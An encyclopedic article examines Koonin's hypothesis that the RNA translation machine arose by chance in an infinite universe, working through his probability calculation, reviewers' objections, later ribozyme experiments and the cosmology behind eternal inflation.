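# Koonin's Eternal-Inflation Argument on the Improbability of Life's Origin

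## Koonin's hypothesis and his calculation

Koonin's eternal-inflation argument is a hypothesis about how life on Earth began. It holds that the first system able to evolve may have been a primitive machine for making proteins, that chance alone may have assembled this machine, and that one could expect such an improbable accident only in an infinite or extremely vast universe. Eugene Koonin, an evolutionary biologist at the US National Center for Biotechnology Information, published it in *The cosmological model of eternal inflation* (2007). An appendix puts the probability of the accident occurring within the part of the universe visible from Earth below 10^-1018. Koonin argued that biologists could not dismiss this possibility, given the weakness of the alternatives at the time, but he did not claim that life actually began this way.

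The paper came out in *Biology Direct*, a journal that Koonin had launched the year before with Laura Landweber of Princeton and David Lipman, a colleague at his own institute. Koonin, Landweber and Lipman (2006) described its review process in *A community experiment with fully open and published peer review*. An author finds three members of the editorial board who will review the manuscript or recruit someone else to do it. The reviewers sign their reports, and the journal prints them with the paper even if all three are hostile. Acceptance therefore meant little more than that enough qualified people had found the work scientific and worth arguing with. Readers can also see the debate, because the paper includes four signed reviews interspersed with Koonin's replies. Sergei Maslov and Itai Yanai broadly welcomed the paper. Eric Bapteste and David Krakauer thought it closer to metaphysics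 than to biology, and some of the clearest statements of what Koonin meant come from his answers to them.

### Why the start of evolution is a puzzle

Proteins carry out most of a living cell's functions. Each is a chain of amino acids, of which cells use 20 kinds, and the order of the amino acids determines how the chain folds and so what it can do. Genes specify this order through RNA, which, like DNA, is a chain of four kinds of nucleotide. In translation, a large molecular machine called the ribosome reads an RNA message three nucleotides at a time and joins amino acids into the matching protein. Each triplet, or codon, stands for one amino acid. Small adaptors called transfer RNAs bring the amino acids to the ribosome. One end of an adaptor pairs with the codon and the other carries the amino acid. A separate set of enzymes loads each kind of adaptor with the right amino acid.

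Even the simplest cells need many parts for translation. In *On the origin of the translation system and the genetic code*, published in the same journal on the same day, Wolf and Koonin (2007) counted at least three RNA molecules and 60 to 80 proteins in the ribosome, about 40 adaptors, 18 to 20 loading enzymes and seven or eight helper proteins. The set of parts also hardly varies. In *The selfish ribosome*, Krupovic and Koonin (2026) report that at least 95 of the roughly 100 genes shared by all cellular life encode parts of the translation system. The core of the system was already complete in the last common ancestor of all living things, so simply aligning the same gene from different species reveals little about how translation began.

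Evolution also needs accurate copying. A replicase is a molecule, protein or RNA, that copies genetic material. In the 1970s the chemist Manfred Eigen and his colleagues worked out how accurate a replicase must be, and Wolf and Koonin state the result simply. If *u* is the chance of an error at each nucleotide and *L* is the number of nucleotides in the genome, then the average number of errors per copy, *uL*, must stay below about one, the Eigen limit. The share of perfect copies is (1 − *u*)^*L*, which is close to e^(−*uL*). That share is 90 percent when copies average 0.1 errors, 37 percent when they average one, and less than 1 percent when they average five. Far enough past the limit, errors accumulate faster than selection can remove them, and the lineage loses the information that made it work. A replicase that errs once per thousand nucleotides, the figure Koonin uses for RNA viruses,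 can sustain a genome of about a thousand nucleotides.

What Koonin calls the first paradox is that evolution cannot start without a replicase, which has to be made by translation, yet translation itself looks like the product of a great deal of evolution. RNA viruses have about the simplest replicases in nature, and even there the main working part is a protein of at least 300 amino acids, which takes at least 900 nucleotides to encode. A lineage already needs a replicase of roughly that quality to preserve a sequence that long.

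Most researchers hope to break the circle with RNA. Some RNA molecules, the ribozymes, speed up chemical reactions as protein enzymes do; biologists found the first of them in the early 1980s. In the RNA world, a proposed early stage of life, RNA both stored information and did the work of enzymes, including copying, and encoded proteins came later. The ribosome is itself a strong hint that something of the kind happened, because the part of it that links amino acids together is RNA. What Koonin doubted in 2007 was the copying. The best ribozymes then available could add about ten nucleotides to an existing strand, slowly, and with at least ten times too many errors to copy long molecules such as themselves. (Laboratories have since gone well beyond this.)

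Even a good RNA replicase would not resolve the second paradox, which concerns translation. Until a translation system makes useful proteins, its parts offer no obvious advantage for selection to act on. Darwin answered the same difficulty about the eye by pointing to simpler eyes, starting from a light-sensitive spot, but even crude translation needs its core components in place together. The other standard answer is that the parts first evolved for different jobs, and Wolf and Koonin tried to map this route. In their scheme, every step brings an advantage of its own. A ribozyme first works better because it binds an amino acid, and a descendant links amino acids into a short chain that helps more. Primitive adaptors evolve to store amino acids and later to deliver them. A second RNA then lines the adaptors up on a built-in template, and eventually the system uses external templates and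 moves along them.

In one of two papers dated 31 May 2007, Wolf and Koonin wrote that the sudden appearance of translation "would appear an outright miracle", and referred readers to the other paper, by Koonin, for a worldview in which it might be possible. In that paper, Koonin judged that no stepwise scenario built on helpful peptides, including his own with Wolf, was complete or had specific evidence behind it.

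Koonin's preprint of *The cosmological model of eternal inflation*, posted that January, had listed four paradoxes. One of the extra two is that accurate translation needs elaborate proteins, which cannot be made without accurate translation. The other concerns the genetic code, because nobody knew how adaptors came to carry the right amino acids before there were enzymes to load them. Koonin concedes in the preprint that a chance origin leaves this last problem unsolved. Some unknown RNA mechanism must have matched the adaptors to their amino acids.

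### Translation by chance

Koonin's solution relies on eternal inflation, an idea from cosmology. Inflation is a burst of extremely fast expansion at the beginning of a universe. In eternal inflation, the expansion always continues somewhere and keeps producing new universes, each infinite as seen from inside. Every such universe contains infinitely many O-regions, Koonin's term for the finite regions that an observer at one point could see. Koonin adopts the conclusion of the cosmologists Jaume Garriga and Alexander Vilenkin that every history the laws of physics permit takes place in infinitely many O-regions. Observers can look back only on a history that produced observers. Koonin calls this anthropic selection, and he insisted to Bapteste that it involves no active process and no goal.

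If that is right, an event can be extremely improbable in any one region and still be the origin of all life. Koonin's proposed event starts in a natural "reactor", perhaps a network of small mineral compartments at a hydrothermal vent, where ordinary chemistry strings nucleotides into RNA of random sequence. In one such reactor, the random molecules by chance include RNAs that together work as a ribosome without any proteins, a few simple adaptors, and a message that encodes a protein replicase. The ribosome translates the message, and the resulting replicase copies the RNAs around it, including those of the ribosome and the message for the replicase. The system now has heredity, so natural selection can improve everything else. Koonin calls this first evolvable assembly the breakthrough system. On this account, RNA did not replicate before this event, so the RNA world, as a population of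 replicating RNA molecules without translation, may never have existed.

Koonin built the machine from RNA alone partly because the loading enzymes and helper proteins of modern translation branched off late in their protein families, so something else must have done their jobs first. Ribozymes from laboratory experiments could already perform the main chemical steps, though nobody had run the whole process without proteins. Koonin also proposed a new explanation for why the genetic code limits the damage from errors so well that fewer than one random code in a million would match it. Biologists usually credit evolution, but Koonin suggested that a much worse code might never have produced a working replicase, in which case observers would find that their history started with a fairly good code.

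Koonin's hypothesis about this particular machine rests on a more general idea, a threshold of complexity below which only chance operates and above which evolution does. Any account of life's origin must place this threshold somewhere between the formation of nucleotides, which had to happen before anything could evolve, and the first cells, which were surely products of evolution. Most researchers put it at the first self-replicating RNA, but Koonin argued that it could be much higher in an infinite universe.

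In an infinite universe, chance also assembles whole cells and even whole forests, but Koonin argues that these cases are vastly rarer than those in which evolution took over early. Once replication exists, selection produces complexity far faster than chance can, so in almost every place with complex life, that life will have arisen from the simplest system capable of evolving. Anyone reconstructing the origin of life should therefore assume that chance produced only as much complexity as evolution needed to begin. This counts against Koonin's own proposal, since the translation machine is the best candidate for the breakthrough system only if no simpler system could evolve. Koonin accepted this and described the translation machine as the upper bound on how complex that system had to be.

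In his reply to Krakauer, Koonin distinguished a strong form of his hypothesis from a general one. The strong form is that the breakthrough system arose by chance with translation already coupled to replication. The general form is only that chance, with anthropic selection, produced whatever minimum complexity evolution needed. Evidence that a short ribozyme can start evolution and lead to translation would refute the strong form, but would only lower the complexity threshold in the general form.

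### The calculation in the appendix

The preprint contains no probability estimate. The published paper adds what Koonin calls a toy calculation, which asks how many RNA molecules an observable region could try out by chance and compares that with the number of possible sequences. These are the inputs:

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Stars in the observable region | 10^22 | Assumption |
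| Habitable planets | 10^21 | One star in ten has one |
| RNA-making volume per planet | 5 × 10^22 cubic cm | 1% of a layer 10 km thick on an Earth-sized planet |
| New RNA molecules | 1 per cubic cm per second | Assumption, the same for every length |
| Time available | 3 × 10^17 seconds | 10 billion years |

Multiplying the last four gives the number of trials, *S*:

*S* = 10^21 × 5 × 10^22 × 1 × 3 × 10^17 ≈ 1.5 × 10^61

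Koonin set these values high on purpose. He calls the number of planets, the volume and the rate of synthesis gross overestimates, and he ignores that long RNA molecules are much harder to make than short ones.

An RNA of *n* nucleotides has four options at each position, which makes 4^*n* possible sequences, or about 10^(0.6*n*). Koonin assumes that exactly one of them will do. Put another way, he takes the specified length, the number of positions that must be exactly right, to be the full length of the molecule. The expected number of successes in one observable region is then

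*E* = *S* / 4^*n*

Setting *E* to 1 gives *n* = log(1.5 × 10^61) / 0.6, so the longest sequence that should arise by chance about once per region is about 102 nucleotides. A ribozyme replicase of that size is conceivable, so under these generous assumptions a single observable region might be enough for an RNA world to start.

Because *n* depends on the logarithm of *S*, changing the inputs hardly affects this result. Ten times as many trials add 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7, nucleotides. The same calculation for one planet instead of 10^21 gives about 67 nucleotides, so all the other planets in the observable region together add only 35. A table in the main text lists 10^20 stars in the observable region while the appendix has 10^22, but because of the logarithm, the smaller figure would only lower *n* from 102 to about 99. The printed formula for *n* also multiplies *S* by *E* where it should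 divide, which doesn't affect the result because *E* equals 1.

The translation machine needs far more. Koonin's minimum is 1,000 nucleotides for the two RNAs of the ribosome, 300 for ten adaptors of 30 each, and 500 for the replicase message, 1,800 in all. The 500 is a low figure even by his own account, since it encodes about 166 amino acids and the viral replicases he cites have at least 300. There are roughly 10^1080 sequences of 1,800 nucleotides, so

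*E* = 1.5 × 10^61 / 10^1080 = 1.5 × 10^-1019

which is below the 10^-1018 that Koonin reports. (Rounding the logarithm of 4 to 0.6 flatters the result a little. Without it, *E* comes to about 3 × 10^-1023.) When an expected number is this small it practically equals the probability of a single success, and Koonin treats the two as one. To expect one such machine, a universe would need nearly 10^1019 observable regions.

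Revising the astronomical estimates could not make this event likely in a single region, because even a billion billion times more trials would change the exponent by only 18. The figure depends almost entirely on the required length of 1,800 nucleotides and on the assumption that only one sequence will work. The odds also depend heavily on how complex a system must be before evolution can begin. If a ribozyme of 102 nucleotides were enough, such beginnings would outnumber translation machines formed by chance by nearly 10^1019 to one.

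Koonin wrote that the model "is not supposed to be realistic by any account". He used it to show how different the probabilities are of a ribozyme and a translation machine arising by chance, and so which picture of the universe each would require. He nevertheless reprinted the estimate of 10^-1018 in his 2011 book *The Logic of Chance*, again based on 1,800 nucleotides. Korthof (2013), reviewing the book in *The Koonin threshold for the Origin of Life on Earth*, complained that such an extraordinary claim needed a much fuller account of the 1,800 nucleotides than an appendix gave.

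### Findings that would refute it

Koonin named several findings that would refute the strong form. For the first, researchers would have to both show that evolution can begin at a lower level of complexity, for instance among replicating RNA molecules, and establish a route from there to translation, by experiment or at least in a compelling model. A ribozyme that copied itself would meet only the first requirement.

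Finding life of independent origin elsewhere in our observable region would also be enough to refute the hypothesis, because an event with odds of 10^-1018 would almost certainly not happen twice in the same region. Koonin's preprint gives the example of two separate origins within the solar system. The published paper predicts that any life found on Mars or on Jupiter's moon Europa will share an ancestor with life on Earth.

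Koonin's argument needs only two cosmological assumptions, that space is infinite and that a finite region can have only a finite number of distinguishable histories. The strong form of the argument fails if either is false, although his appendix relaxes the first slightly by allowing for a universe that is finite but extremely vast. The argument does not require a multiverse or all the details of eternal inflation.

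The general form is harder to refute, as Koonin admitted to Krakauer. He thought it would fail if selection in a meaningful sense turned out to operate before any genetic material replicated, an idea he regarded with suspicion in 2007 but has since moved towards. *The first major transition* (Koonin 2026) describes simple compartments that grew and divided before they contained any genes, with a primitive selection already favouring the most stable. In this account, RNA replicators come next, at first as selfish elements inside the compartments. In his 2026 paper with Krupovic, the ribosome starts out as the partner of an RNA replicase and coded translation develops afterwards, the reverse of the order in the strong form. Selection among gene-free compartments, if it occurred, is the sort of thing he had said could make the general form obsolete too.

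## Disputes over the numbers and the chemistry

To reach a probability of 10^-1018, Koonin assumes that all 1,800 nucleotides must be exactly right and must come together in a single event. He also assumes that random RNA forms at the same generous rate whatever its length, and that only chance was at work until the machine was complete. Critics can question all four assumptions. Relaxing the first two makes the machine much more likely, while a more realistic rate makes it far less likely. If the last is wrong, the machine never had to form by chance alone, which is the event the calculation describes.

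### How many sequences would work

Real RNAs tolerate many changes. Some positions in a ribozyme need a particular nucleotide, others only have to pair with a partner elsewhere in the molecule, and many can hold anything. The odds therefore depend on the specified length, *s*, and not on the total. If a fraction *f* of random sequences does the job, then *f* = 4^-*s*, and Koonin's formula becomes

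*E* = *S* / 4^*s*

Given Koonin's 1.5 × 10^61 trials, a system of 1,800 nucleotides in which about 102 must be exactly right should arise about once per observable region. The other 1,698 do not lower the expected number, because his rate of synthesis is the same for every length.

Laboratory work gives some idea of *f* for simple ribozymes. Chemists make a pool of random RNAs, typically around 10^15, and select the ones that carry out a chosen reaction. *How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?* (Higgs, 2026) reports an estimate by Higgs's group that one random sequence in 10^12 or 10^13 works as a hammerhead ribozyme, a small RNA that cuts other RNA. That is equivalent to 20 to 22 specified positions.

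RNAs that copy RNA are rarer. In *A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand*, Gianni, Kwok and colleagues (2026) describe a 45-nucleotide copier called QT45, from Philipp Holliger's laboratory in Cambridge. They estimate that 9.5 × 10^-17 of random sequences would fold and work as it does, equivalent to specifying about 27 positions. They found its ancestor and two unrelated copiers in a pool of only about 1.2 × 10^13 sequences. At the estimated frequency, such a pool had about a 1 in 900 chance of containing even one QT ribozyme, so copiers of some kind are probably much more common than the estimate for QT45 suggests.

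Nobody has a comparable figure for a translation machine. Koonin's has 13 molecules (two ribosomal RNAs, ten adaptors and a message), so a budget of 102 exact positions leaves fewer than eight for each, well under half of what a hammerhead needs. Suppose instead that each of the 13 were as common as a hammerhead, at 1 in 10^12. The odds of getting them all right at once would be 1 in 10^156, and the expected number per region about 10^-95. That is over 900 orders of magnitude better than Koonin's figure and still hopeless. (These conversions and the worked cases that follow are simple arithmetic on published figures. They do not appear in the papers themselves.)

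### Parts that form separately

The figure of 10^-95 treats the 13 molecules as one long sequence that has to form correctly in a single event. Koonin's scenario doesn't require this, since his reactor is full of separate RNAs and a good adaptor can persist until a good ribosomal RNA forms. At his rate, a cubic metre of reactor makes about 10^13 molecules in four months, roughly the half-life of QT45 under its laboratory conditions. These should include about ten copies of any part as common as a hammerhead. Almost any cubic metre would therefore contain all the parts if each were that common, even though they had no realistic chance of forming together in a single event.

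This stops working once the parts become demanding. For a single fully specified piece of 500 nucleotides, such as Koonin's replicase message,

*E* = 1.5 × 10^61 / 4^500 ≈ 10^-240

and that is before it has met anything else. For a case in between, suppose that the adaptors are easy and only the two ribosomal RNAs and the message are hard. If those three have to arise in the same cubic metre within the same four months, somewhere in the observable region, each can have about 48 exact positions. Separate formation therefore raises the budget from 102 positions to about 145, which helps, but 145 is a long way from 1,800. The sum also ignores that the parts have to find each other and fit together.

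Long RNAs could also form by fusion. In *The Biological Big Bang model for the major transitions in evolution*, published three months after the eternal-inflation paper, Koonin (2007) proposed that complex RNAs emerged from a pool of smaller elements that constantly recombined and fused. Joining pieces reaches a given length faster, but random joining does not favour the right sequence. It improves the odds of getting that sequence only if something preserves or copies the useful pieces in the meantime, in which case selection has already begun.

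### How random RNA grows

Koonin deliberately ignored the fact that a molecule of 1,800 nucleotides would form far less often than one of 45. *Emergence of life in an inflationary universe* (Totani, 2020) accounts for this difference. Totani, an astronomer at the University of Tokyo, modelled RNA growing on clay from activated nucleotides, which carry a chemical group that readies them to bond. These join a chain one at a time and at random. By the time the supply runs down, the average chain has gained about one nucleotide, so a long chain requires an improbable run of additions. The yield of chains with *l* nucleotides falls roughly as 1/*l*!, where *l*! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to *l*.

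The chain must also have the right sequence, which for a fully specified molecule has a probability of 1 in 4^*l*. In Totani's baseline case, the number of stars *N* needed for one success is given by

ln *N* = ln(*l*!) + *l* ln 4 − ln *C*

The constant *C* is the number of attempts per star. Totani assumes that one star in ten has a habitable planet, that each such planet has 10^25 activated nucleotides, and that there is one cycle of growth a year for 500 million years. These values make *C* about 5 × 10^32. He also assumes that a working RNA, once formed, always goes on to evolve. His full equation also has terms for slower growth and for more than one working sequence.

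| Where one success should occur | Stars | Length of RNA |
|---|---|---|
| Around a single star | 1 | 21 |
| In a galaxy | 10^11 | 27 |
| In the observable region | 10^22 | 32 |
| Inflation lasted twice the minimum | 10^100 | 66 |
| Inflation lasted three times the minimum | 10^178 | 97 |

Twice the minimum inflation needed to explain why the observable region is so uniform would make the uniform part of the universe about 10^78 times larger than what we can see. Totani avoided eternal inflation because it is hard to confirm by observation, and asked whether one ordinary inflated universe would be enough for life to arise. He thinks it would, since he hopes that a replicase of between 40 and 100 nucleotides could work.

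An RNA that should form once in the observable region is only 11 nucleotides longer than one that should form around a typical star. Totani concludes that the RNA length needed for life would have to be finely tuned for us to expect one success per star, so life starts either very easily or hardly ever.

Totani's and Koonin's estimates of how often a fully specified RNA of 45 nucleotides forms differ by more than 60 orders of magnitude. There are about 10^27 possible sequences of that length. Koonin's inflated rate gives 1.5 × 10^40 molecules per planet, so any one sequence should appear about 10^13 times on each. In Totani's baseline model, it appears once per roughly 10^50 stars. The factor 45! accounts for 56 of those orders of magnitude, and it lowers Totani's estimate because his model adds nucleotides one at a time. The rest of the difference comes mainly from Koonin's larger supply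 of molecules.

If the translation machine is treated as one molecule of 1,800 nucleotides, Totani's equation gives about 10^6,130 stars, while Koonin's calculation implies about 10^1,041. Inflation would produce even the larger number if it lasted about 80 times the minimum duration.

One objection is that real chemistry may be much better than random addition at building long chains, because short chains might join end to end (ligation). Totani replies that nobody had shown ligation from realistic starting materials, and that it needs a high concentration of short chains, which random growth does not supply. He also distrusts reports of very long chains, because clumps of short ones can look like long ones. He regards only chains of up to about ten nucleotides as conclusively shown.

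Totani takes growth over several cycles more seriously. If some chains stay on the clay until the next batch of nucleotides arrives, a chain of 40 can form in five runs of eight, and (8!)^5 is about 10^23, whereas 40! is about 10^48. If a fifth of the chains survive each cycle, the chain length attainable in the observable region rises from 32 nucleotides to 42, and he accepts that life might then have begun there more than once. He cannot rule out autocatalysis, in which products speed up their own formation, but thinks its role under natural conditions is highly uncertain. He argues that an inflationary universe makes it unnecessary. That may be right, but it is no reason to think that faster chemistry was absent on the early Earth.

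These choices matter a great deal for a short ribozyme. Putting the experimentally measured abundance of QT45 into Totani's five-cycle model lowers the number of stars needed for one success from 10^50 to about 2 × 10^15, or the stars in some 20,000 galaxies. The observable region would then contain millions of successes. However, the model's survival rate between cycles is a guess.

### Whether chance had to do it all

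Three of Koonin's reviewers raised objections about the biology. Eric Bapteste asked why replication and translation had to arise together. In his view, selection needs only a population of imperfect replicators of any kind, perhaps molecules or crystals copying themselves on mineral surfaces, and translation could have evolved gradually afterwards. The first replication would still be hard to explain, but much less would have to arise by chance. Koonin's printed replies to Bapteste deal mostly with other matters. His answer to the biological point is the paper's second paradox, that a half-built translation system offers no clear advantage. He also told Sergei Maslov that one could hope for a lower threshold for evolution to begin, but that there was no strong evidence for evolution below the level of translation and no compelling model of it.

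David Krakauer objected that Koonin had treated natural selection as the only alternative to luck, although physics and chemistry also produce order. His example was a proposal by Eric Smith and Harold Morowitz about the reverse citric acid cycle, a loop of reactions that some microbes use to build organic molecules from carbon dioxide. They argued that energy flowing through the early Earth favoured this cycle over competing reactions, making the core of metabolism a likely outcome. Koonin called this a legitimate line of research that still had a long way to go. Even if metabolism arises reliably, that would not explain where the first specific RNA sequences came from, although it could make RNA much easier to produce.

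Maslov raised the opposite objection, that places that make RNA might be so rare that their scarcity would matter far more than the improbability of the machine. Koonin answered with results published while the paper was under review. They indicated that pores in hydrothermal vents could concentrate nucleotides to high levels, provided that nucleotides formed there at a reasonable rate, which the results did not establish. Maslov's objection makes little difference to Koonin's main figure, however. Koonin allows about 5 × 10^43 cubic centimetres of RNA-making volume in the observable region, and cutting that to one cubic centimetre would change an exponent of more than 1,000 by only 44. But the same cut would make a ribozyme with close to 102 specified positions very unlikely to arise in that region.

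### What RNA can now do without proteins

In 2007 Koonin said the best RNA-copying ribozymes could add about ten nucleotides, though Higgs credits a 2001 ribozyme with 14. By 2013 a ribozyme could make an RNA of more than 200 nucleotides, longer than itself, but only from suitable templates. Later ribozymes copied both strands of short RNAs, so the RNAs multiplied exponentially, and one repeatedly copied a hammerhead ribozyme accurately enough that it still worked.

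Attwater, Raguram and colleagues (2018), in *Ribozyme-catalysed RNA synthesis using triplet building blocks*, solved a different problem, which is that an RNA has to fold to act as a ribozyme, but its folds make it hard for another ribozyme to copy. The team supplied nucleotides already joined in threes, which bind more firmly than single ones and pull the folds apart. Their ribozyme made both strands of its own catalytic part in segments, which the team could assemble into a new working ribozyme.

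The earlier copiers had roughly 150 to 300 nucleotides, far too many for chance to supply easily. QT45 is much smaller, and Gianni and colleagues obtained it in 18 rounds of selection starting from random RNA. It also uses triplets and works in slightly alkaline ice at −7 °C. Self-copying takes two steps, because a ribozyme must first make its complementary strand and then use that as the template for a new copy of itself. QT45 can do both:

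- Given all 64 possible triplets, it made its complementary strand with an accuracy of 94.1 percent per nucleotide. The yield after 72 days was about 0.2 percent.
- It made itself at a similar yield, but only from a chosen set of triplets and with the help of one ready-made piece of six nucleotides. Without that piece, the ribozyme tended to stick to its own template and block the copying.

The two steps took place in separate reactions, so QT45 does not yet sustain its own replication. It also makes too many errors. At an error rate of 5.9 percent over 45 nucleotides, it makes about 2.7 errors per copy, well above the Eigen limit of about one. Gianni and colleagues modelled a population with this accuracy and found that working versions would make up less than 0.5 percent of it. At 97.4 percent accuracy, which an earlier, larger triplet ribozyme had reached, the share would be about 12 percent.

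Koonin's refutation test has two requirements: evolution below the level of translation and a route from there to translation. QT45 comes close to meeting the first. Higgs already counts it as showing that ribozymes can replicate themselves, but the test requires a closed cycle with inherited variation. The hammerhead experiment did not meet the first requirement either, because the RNA that survived repeated copying depended on a ribozyme that the experimenters provided. Neither result addresses the second requirement.

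*Three Biopolymers and Origin of Life Scenarios* (Agmon, 2024) draws on work showing that constructs of the ribosome's amino-acid-joining region are active on their own. This supports a small, simple beginning for one component of translation, although translation also requires joining amino acids in an order set by a message. Agmon thinks the evidence favours an RNA–protein system from the start and gives an RNA replicase negligible likelihood, but she wrote this two years before QT45.

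The adaptors must also be loaded with amino acids. RNAs of only five nucleotides can attach an amino acid to themselves without any protein, almost as efficiently as a modern loading enzyme, according to Babajanyan, Wolf and colleagues (2023), in *Coevolution of reproducers and replicators at the origin of life*. There are only 1,024 sequences of that length, so chance would constantly produce such molecules. This makes the loading step look easy, but does not explain how each adaptor came to carry the amino acid that matches its codon. Koonin (2017), in *Frozen Accident Pushing 50*, concluded that nobody had a compelling explanation for those assignments, and that physical attraction between amino acids and their triplets did not seem to provide one.

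### The search for a route by selection

Wolf and Koonin acknowledged the "formidable difficulties" of their 2007 stepwise scheme. It needed adaptors that could recognise an amino acid, load themselves with it and then dock in order on a larger RNA, and nobody had made an RNA that did all of this. They also argued that translation by RNA alone must at some stage have come within about a factor of ten of modern accuracy, because many protein families had already diversified before today's loading enzymes appeared. This is a problem for the chance hypothesis too, because a translation system that arose by chance would still have had to evolve that accuracy without those enzymes.

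The rival "triplicase" hypothesis looks better now than it did when Wolf and Koonin were writing. According to this hypothesis, the ribosome's ancestor was an RNA copier that joined triplets carried by adaptors, which would explain why ribosomes move along a message three nucleotides at a time. Wolf and Koonin doubted it, mainly because such a copier would have to be very advanced. QT45, which is only 45 nucleotides long, can join triplets. It is not a triplicase, because it uses free triplets rather than ones carried by adaptors, but it weakens the argument that copying three nucleotides at a time requires great complexity.

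Their own scheme starts with amino acids and short peptides that make ribozymes work better, but the evidence for this effect is thin. Higgs describes experiments in which ordinary peptides improved ribozymes no more than threefold. One peptide improved them more than a hundredfold, but it contained an unusual chemical group. He grades current understanding of how translation arose as "Weak". Yet he thinks it would be almost impossible for translation to arise unless RNA copying came first, which is close to what Koonin's calculation implies for a single observable region.

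Since reprinting the chance estimate in 2011, Koonin has worked mostly on selection. His 2023 paper with Babajanyan and colleagues already includes gene-free compartments like those in his 2026 account, and it models the conditions under which such compartments and the RNAs replicating inside them could survive together.

Koonin returned to peptides in October 2026 with *Computational modeling of an RNA-peptide world*, in which he, Sahakyan and Wolf simulated the evolution of short RNAs atom by atom. They found that random peptides sped up this evolution, stabilised the folds and produced a wider variety of structures. They suggest that RNA and uncoded peptides interacted from the earliest stages and that this eventually drove the evolution of translation. The simulations cover only short RNAs and their complexes with peptides, so the step to a coded message remains a hypothesis.

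## What an infinite universe does and does not explain

Koonin proposed chance as an alternative to a route by selection. His proposal requires an enormous number of places where the chance event could occur, and he turned to cosmology to supply them.

### From inflation to endless repetition

Koonin borrowed the argument from Garriga and Vilenkin's *Many worlds in one*. During inflation, a high-energy field fills space and drives its expansion. Inflation ends in a given place when that energy turns into hot matter, which for anyone who later lives there is the Big Bang. Quantum fluctuations make this happen earlier in some places than in others. In most models, the places still inflating grow so fast that their total volume keeps increasing, which makes inflation eternal. Observers inside a region where inflation has ended would naturally treat moments of equal density as simultaneous, and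 by that definition their universe is infinite.

Garriga and Vilenkin then argue that only finitely many histories can unfold in one observable region. Classical physics would allow infinitely many, because one could describe a history in ever finer detail, but quantum mechanics limits the detail. They divide the region's past into *c* cells of space and time and sort the physical quantities in each cell into *b* bins, which allows *b*^*c* histories. With cells the size of an atom, the total is at most about 10^(10^150). They also derive a finite number from limits on the entropy of a finite region. Both arguments have weaknesses. The first puts all states of extreme density, such as those inside black holes, into a single bin, and the second assumes a limit that physicists have conjectured but not proved. Garriga and Vilenkin called their case "far from being a rigorous proof", though they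 found it plausible.

Infinitely many regions and finitely many possible histories guarantee only that at least one history occurs infinitely often. Every possible history will do so if the regions also vary at random. *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology* argues that because the regions develop independently and each possible history has some chance of occurring, each occurs infinitely often with probability 1. Koonin mentions quantum randomness but leaves it off his list of essential assumptions. He could arguably have left out the assumption of finitely many histories instead, because an event with a fixed chance above zero in each of infinitely many independent regions will happen in some of them, however many histories are possible. Finiteness matters for the stranger claim that exact copies of Earth exist.

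Koonin distinguishes the probability *p* that life arises in a given region from the probability *P* that it arises somewhere. For *N* independent regions,

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If *p*, the probability that the translation machine assembles by chance in one region, is 10^-1018, Koonin's upper limit, then *P*, the probability that it assembles in at least one region, is about 63 percent with 10^1018 regions, over 99.99 percent with ten times as many, and 1 with infinitely many. The number of regions doesn't change *p*, so an infinite universe doesn't make the machine any easier to assemble. It explains why a machine exists somewhere, and anthropic selection explains why observers find one in their own past.

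Koonin's argument depends only on the number of trials, so it does not need a multiverse. A large enough finite universe, like Totani's, would also work. *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (Lacki 2016) adds two other sources of endless trials: a universe that cycles endlessly, and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome occurs on some branch.

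### How secure the cosmology is

In 2007 Koonin described eternal inflation as unproved but strongly preferred, which was too confident about the "eternal" part. Even Linde, one of the theory's founders, reports in *A brief history of the multiverse* (2015) that some physicists love it and others hate it. Paul Steinhardt, who raised the possibility of endless inflation in an early model, became a fierce opponent of the inflationary multiverse. On Linde's account, inflation is eternal in any model where quantum fluctuations could at some stage have produced density variations about as large as the density itself. Whether that ever happened depends on conditions far outside what astronomers can observe.

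Cosmologists can observe the pattern that inflation should have left in the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation from the early universe. One key number is the spectral index, which describes how the strength of the early density ripples varies with their size. Two long-favoured models, Starobinsky and Higgs inflation, predict a value between 0.960 and 0.967. McDonough and Ferreira (2025), in *The spectrum of $n_s$ constraints from DESI and CMB data*, combined three microwave experiments and obtained 0.969 ± 0.003, which is compatible with both models. Adding the DESI survey, which measures distances from the clustering of galaxies, raised the value to 0.974 ± 0.0025, which disagrees with both models by more than two standard deviations.

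The problem may be in the data. The microwave results and DESI differ by 2.8 standard deviations under the standard cosmological model, and McDonough and Ferreira trace the shift to that difference. *A Global Overview of Starobinsky Inflation beyond slow-roll with CMB-BAO data* (2026) likewise reports that the microwave datasets agree with one another. Also, no one has detected the gravitational waves that inflation should have produced. *Reheating matters* (2026) cites an upper limit of 3.8 percent on their strength relative to the density ripples, but many models predict a signal well below that.

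These measurements help cosmologists choose between models of inflation, but they do not show whether inflation is still going on elsewhere. Garriga and Vilenkin accept that no information can currently reach us from other regions. Koonin's weaker requirement, that space is infinite, is easier to defend, but no observation of a finite region can establish it either.

### Whether certainty somewhere explains anything

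In his review, Bapteste feared that anthropic selection would bring purpose back into biology, as if life had arisen so that someone could observe the universe. Koonin called that idea "pernicious nonsense", because anthropic selection as he used the term, meaning the "weak" anthropic principle, has no goal. Bapteste then restated the argument as a matter of large numbers and found it dry and "panglossian", after Voltaire's Dr Pangloss, who believes he lives in the best of all possible worlds. Koonin replied that an infinite universe contains infinitely many better ones.

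Bapteste also asked why biologists should not invoke necessity for the next hard problem if it can solve this one. Koonin's best answer is that histories requiring more luck than it takes to start evolution are much rarer. But that answer requires a way to compare how common different histories are, and David Krakauer said Koonin didn't have one.

Krakauer compared the hypothesis to the idea that the digits of pi contain the whole history of the world. Even if they do, nobody can say how likely we are to find it there. An RNA molecule, an eye and a complete biosphere assembled in one step are all certain to occur somewhere in an infinite universe, so this certainty is no reason to prefer one account of life's origin over another. He added that nothing could refute the hypothesis, since translation might have arisen by chance even if it could also have arisen by selection.

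Koonin has the better case on refutation. A second, independent origin of life nearby would leave the strong form of his hypothesis logically possible, but so improbable that nobody should believe it. Evidence counts against any hypothesis about chance in this way. His reply that probability is frequency in an infinite universe is less secure, because frequencies in an infinite collection depend on the order of counting. Half of the whole numbers are even if one counts 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. Counting two odd numbers for every even one (1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on) also reaches every number eventually, but makes only a third of them even.

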